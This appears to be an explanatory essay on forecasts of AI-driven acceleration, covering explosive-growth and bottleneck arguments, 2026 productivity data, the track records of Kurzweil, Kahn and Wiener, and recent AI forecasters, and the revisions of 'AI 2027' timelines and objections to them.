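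Wider loops are more likely to accelerate but slower to do so. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration alone, 65% for the loop through chip technology and 80% for the loop through chip production. These odds rely on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support. Building a copy of a factory requires no new ideas, but it takes years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the wider loops may take five to 20 years to transform society, rather than a few months.

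### Explosive growth or bottlenecks

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of explosive growth by 2100, which they define as growth at about ten times the rate typical of today's leading economies. Their basic argument for faster growth is that companies can buy more machines but cannot quickly produce more people. If AI could do people's work, companies could expand the workforce by investing, as they now expand factories.

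Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed a dozen arguments for and against this view. They found that many objections lacked numbers. Scarce minerals or energy must limit growth eventually, for instance, but critics rarely calculate whether the limit would apply at 3% a year or 300%. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against putting much confidence in their own estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

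Jones accepts that AI could accelerate growth but expects "weak links" to delay it. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing. He thinks the large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses this argument.

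Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that the productivity of machines on individual tasks in the United States has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because productivity on that task then grows at the faster rate. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises the paper as finding that automation produced about half of past growth and that AI may cause explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years.

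The model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which applies the pace of Moore's law everywhere. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by then, because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes.

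Weak links therefore imply slow growth if machines take over tasks at roughly the historical pace, but not on their own. In the past, engineers usually had to design a separate machine for each kind of work, whereas a new AI model can improve at thousands of tasks at once. This difference is a good reason to doubt the 75-year delay. It is weaker support for 30% growth by 2040, because the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

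### Regulation, physical production and demand for human work

Governments and local communities could prevent rapid automation even where it is technically possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. One reply is that countries that restrict automation would fall behind. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 20% a year while the other grew by 2%, the first would be five times as large after ten years. This gap would put great pressure on the slower country to change its rules, but only after another country had shown that such growth was possible.

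Physical production is a more basic constraint. If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital can grow by 20% a year only if each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year. Today it produces roughly a third of that. Automated factories could close part of the gap by running day and night. Stanford's researchers also expect output per unit of capital to rise in an automated economy, so they dropped Nordhaus's test of that ratio.

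Nordhaus doubts that natural resources must prevent growth from speeding up, because products can come to need far less of them. The energy needed for a computation, for example, has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case, because the materials needed for a house or a meal cannot fall by nearly as much.

People may also keep wanting other people to teach their children, care for them or perform music. Suppose half of all spending goes to such services, whose productivity never rises, while output of everything else grows by 40% a year. Total output then grows by 20%. If other goods become so cheap that human services take up 95% of spending, total growth falls to 2%, even though output of everything else still grows by 40%. Coey (2025) therefore argues that slow overall growth is compatible with radical change in large parts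 of the economy and much higher living standards.

Nordhaus raises the possibility that superintelligent machines would take over new tasks faster than people could invent them. In that case, people could not rely on new kinds of work always appearing, though some work could still be left to them because others prefer human company.

### Productivity in 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour of work outside farming, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Hours worked did not rise. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that this could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while the economy grew at a 4.3% rate.

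One quarter is weak evidence, however. Quartz (2026) reported that the first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and that the rate had been 2.1% in the second quarter and 0.3% in the first. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.4%, only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI may have contributed, but the period begins three years before the release of ChatGPT. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year, so there is no sign yet that AI is speeding up physical production.

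These figures leave out benefits that people do not pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that suggest chatbots are worth much more to their users than AI companies earn from them. Such benefits improve people's lives, but they do not help pay for more chips.

Several years of productivity growth above 4%, including in manufacturing and construction, would strengthen the case for explosive growth. So would a much faster rise in capital's share of income, or a rise towards 100% in capital's share of spending on electronics. The case for bottlenecks would be stronger if AI kept improving quickly while productivity growth stayed between 2% and 3%, and spending and employment shifted towards work that AI could not do.

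A few more years of ordinary growth would not rule out an explosion, because Jones's model also has slow growth before one. The speed of automation could show sooner whether an explosion is coming. Under the assumptions used above, 2% growth requires machines to take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and 20% growth requires almost 9%. Regular surveys of the tasks people still do at work, across many occupations, could detect a difference that large within a few years.

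## How forecasts based on growth curves have turned out

Many forecasts based on growth curves have passed their target dates, so people can compare them with what happened. Different assessors have reached widely different conclusions about their accuracy. Forecasts of what a technology would be able to do have often differed in accuracy from forecasts of how people would use it.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

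In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil used his law of accelerating returns to predict life in 2009, 2019 and later years. He graded the 2009 predictions himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in January 2010 he counted 108 of them, called 89 entirely correct and expected another 13 to come true within a few years. He later counted 147 and judged 127 (86%) correct.

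Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied predictions about AI, had nine volunteers grade 172 statements from Kurzweil's book on a five-point scale from true to false. He described the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). His instructions gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. They told volunteers to accept a statement only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and to give vague wording no benefit of the doubt. Obvious predictions counted in full, which helped Kurzweil. A separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia graded the same statements. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

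| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil rated his remaining 12% partially correct, and the volunteers' remaining grades were "cannot decide". For 2019, just over half of all grades were a plain "false". Armstrong still considered the 2009 results much better than chance because many of the predictions were quite specific. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

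Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how they read ordinary words. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and maintained that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey's forecast that only about 25% of memory chips and 6% of other chips would be three-dimensional by 2015. He also defended a prediction about displays built into glasses by arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

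The percentages also depend on how the grader divides the text into statements. The five 2019 statements that every volunteer marked false were all about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. One technology that failed to arrive therefore counted as several errors, and one correct trend in computing can likewise make several statements true.

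Kurzweil's forecast of computing power in 2019 was about 1,800 times too high, although computing is the field his law fits best. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 to perform 20 million billion calculations a second. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion. The gap is nearly 11 doublings. If the cost of computing halved every year, as Kurzweil believed it was doing in 2001, closing the gap would take 11 years. At the rate graphics processors became cheaper from 2015 to 2022, it would take about 40.

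Predictions about software did better. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks arrived shortly before 2019, and that nobody could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the results of the methods then in use. This supports Kurzweil's view that new methods replace exhausted ones, even though hardware fell far short of his predictions.

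His predictions about daily life were often wrong even when the devices existed. He was right that portable computers would become lighter and thinner, but wrong that people would typically carry a dozen of them, many in clothing and jewellery. He expected software to do most of the teaching in schools while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. For 2019 he predicted that most meetings and lessons would take place remotely. This became true in many places only in 2020, because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for about a decade, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

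### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

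About 45% of the evaluated forecasts from *The Year 2000* were judged correct. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to homes did very well. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did very badly.

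Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between one to five and five to one. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given everything on the main list a better than 83% chance (five to one). If so, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is harder to say whether 45 is a poor result.

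The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields: transport and infrastructure, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967, which let people make accurate long-term forecasts.

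Computing's record of rapid improvement probably explains part of why its forecasts did better, but aerospace had also improved rapidly for decades by 1967, and its forecasts were among the failures. A visible trend helped only where it continued. Most of the computing forecasts also did not depend on an exact growth rate. Over 33 years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 93,000-fold, and one that doubles every three years grows about 2,000-fold. Businesses would have come to rely on computers at either rate. Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was a specific figure, so its accuracy did depend on the growth rate.

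### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most, included his own forecasts.

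| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon for an 80% success rate at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
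| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress. Todd considers them only slightly too optimistic, because what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to 18 months. But that means the wait could be three times as long as predicted, which would be a large error in a forecast covering several years.

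Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A gain from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

Extrapolating the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem, instead of the score itself, gives a much better forecast, but only from the right starting point. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and about 41% a year later, so the odds rose 34-fold. Another nine months at that pace would bring the score to about 90%, close to the actual 94%. However, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024. Starting from that score, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method predicts 55%.

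Some forecasters did well for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, almost exactly right. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of computer security. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, respondents expected 88%, but the best model reached 81%. Underestimation was therefore not nearly universal for 2025, though most of the forecasts for 2026 were too low.

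### How the writers of "AI 2027" graded themselves

The best-known forecast of recursive self-improvement, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile" case, faster than about four in five of the futures they thought possible.

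Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, graded its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 100% means exactly on schedule. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average was 75% when they weighted every prediction equally instead of every category. They raised their estimate to 75% in July 2026, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

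The individual results were uneven:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual rate of revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A company value of $500 billion, which the scenario placed in June 2025, came in October.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the writers' model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
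- AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the writers now think they overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

Revenue later rose well above the scenario's projection. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the scenario's projection of $38 billion for the leading company at that time.

These are good results for such a specific forecast, even though the writers graded themselves. But they mostly test the part of the scenario in which people still do the research. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation slows the predicted curve without changing its shape, but the actual shape depends on the feedback loop, which was too weak to test in 2025.

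### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, of forecasts directly about recursive self-improvement. Eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029.

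The question used a measure called effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. It is how many times more computation developers would have needed to match a newer model using only the older model's methods. Progress counts as three times as fast if effective compute grows as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median forecast for acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI had outperformed people on month-long open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. If AI did achieve this, most of the disagreement between the groups about acceleration would therefore disappear.

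The superforecasters and experts also disagreed about the chances of extreme societal events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress became ten times as fast. Several superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such effects. The medians are sensitive to who took part, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by factors of a thousand or more.

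Nobody can grade this forecast yet, but for it to come true, the two-year period has to begin by the end of 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled does not meet the condition, because it used a different measure and covered less than a year or so of faster progress. However, METR compared Anthropic's pace with 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in most of the years from 2018, so the threshold could be closer than a doubling suggests.

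### A revision that rests largely on one estimate

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind "AI 2027", updates its forecast dates for three milestones every few months. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher would let the company do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI outperforms the best experts at almost every task.

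The table follows the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress of the group.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027; even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
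| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave much later dates for the other two, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

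Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave chances of 35% to 65% that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason.

They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4%. By that estimate, progress on this measure was five months ahead of "AI 2027", though in February it had been well behind.

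They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
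| Keep only runs of the August model that show a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods use data about the same company over the same few months. The last method also keeps only the model runs that match an observation that had less than a 4% chance under the model. Such a low probability may mean the model is wrong, and selecting runs doesn't change its equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

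The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR credited AI with 80% of a doubling, which on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3, and the same method then gives 1.2, which is no higher than the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May. If progress did double but AI was responsible for only half of the acceleration, AI's effect was 1.4.

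### Objections to the revision

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but two weeks later gave several reasons for doubt in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli argues that the assessment is evidence about automating AI research but not about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect that step to take long usually think it needs data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect, and METR's findings at Anthropic give them no reason to change their minds.

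Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of their own speed. In the model he uses, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, a company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar choice, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli derives a speed-up of only about 1.3 times from this answer. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but OpenAI's question is more careful than asking people how many times faster AI makes them.

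Google DeepMind's recent progress is also evidence against the idea that strong internal models give a company a decisive advantage in research. If they did, companies with weaker internal models should fall further behind, but DeepMind's public models largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Tadepalli accepts that a gap in unreleased models may remain.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons on tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' real work. For an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from test results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October.

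This is the strongest evidence that tests overstate how well AI does ordinary research work, but the comparison may understate it. Real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil as stated. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

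Others accept the direction of the revision but not its size. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

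### Errors about a trend and errors about its effects

A forecaster can misjudge how fast a technology will improve, or predict that correctly and still misjudge its effects. Kurzweil made both kinds of error. Better data on chip prices would have corrected his hardware figure for 2019, but not his expectation that people would hold most of their meetings remotely.

Forecasters have recently predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities. Todd and most of the others he graded correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, but their forecasts for mathematics were far too low. Forecasts of use also missed by less than forecasts of ability. They put the share of work tasks using AI at 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%. Someone who had correctly predicted the test scores and inferred an upheaval in employment by 2026 would have been wrong.

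The forecasts erred in both directions, so forecasters cannot correct for the errors by always expecting faster growth. The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios and the recent AI forecasts were too low, while von Foerster's population formula and Kurzweil's computing figure were too high. In each case the forecaster's main mistake was about whether the growth rate would rise, hold or fall, which was hard to predict from the earlier part of the curve.

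The six failed forecasts in Todd's results are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the failures mostly share one cause. Mathematics, programming and time horizons all improved faster than expected in the same 18 months, largely because the faster trend that began in 2024 continued. The failures are good evidence against assuming that AI will return to its earlier pace next month, but much weaker evidence about 2030.

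Kurzweil's record shows that a forecast's past accuracy can be misleading. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing halved about once a year from 1985 until the mid-2000s. A review of forecasts in 2001 would therefore have had more than 15 years of data showing that a yearly halving was about right and that more cautious forecasts had been too slow. From 2005 to 2015, however, the cost of computing on general-purpose processors halved only once every 3.4 years.
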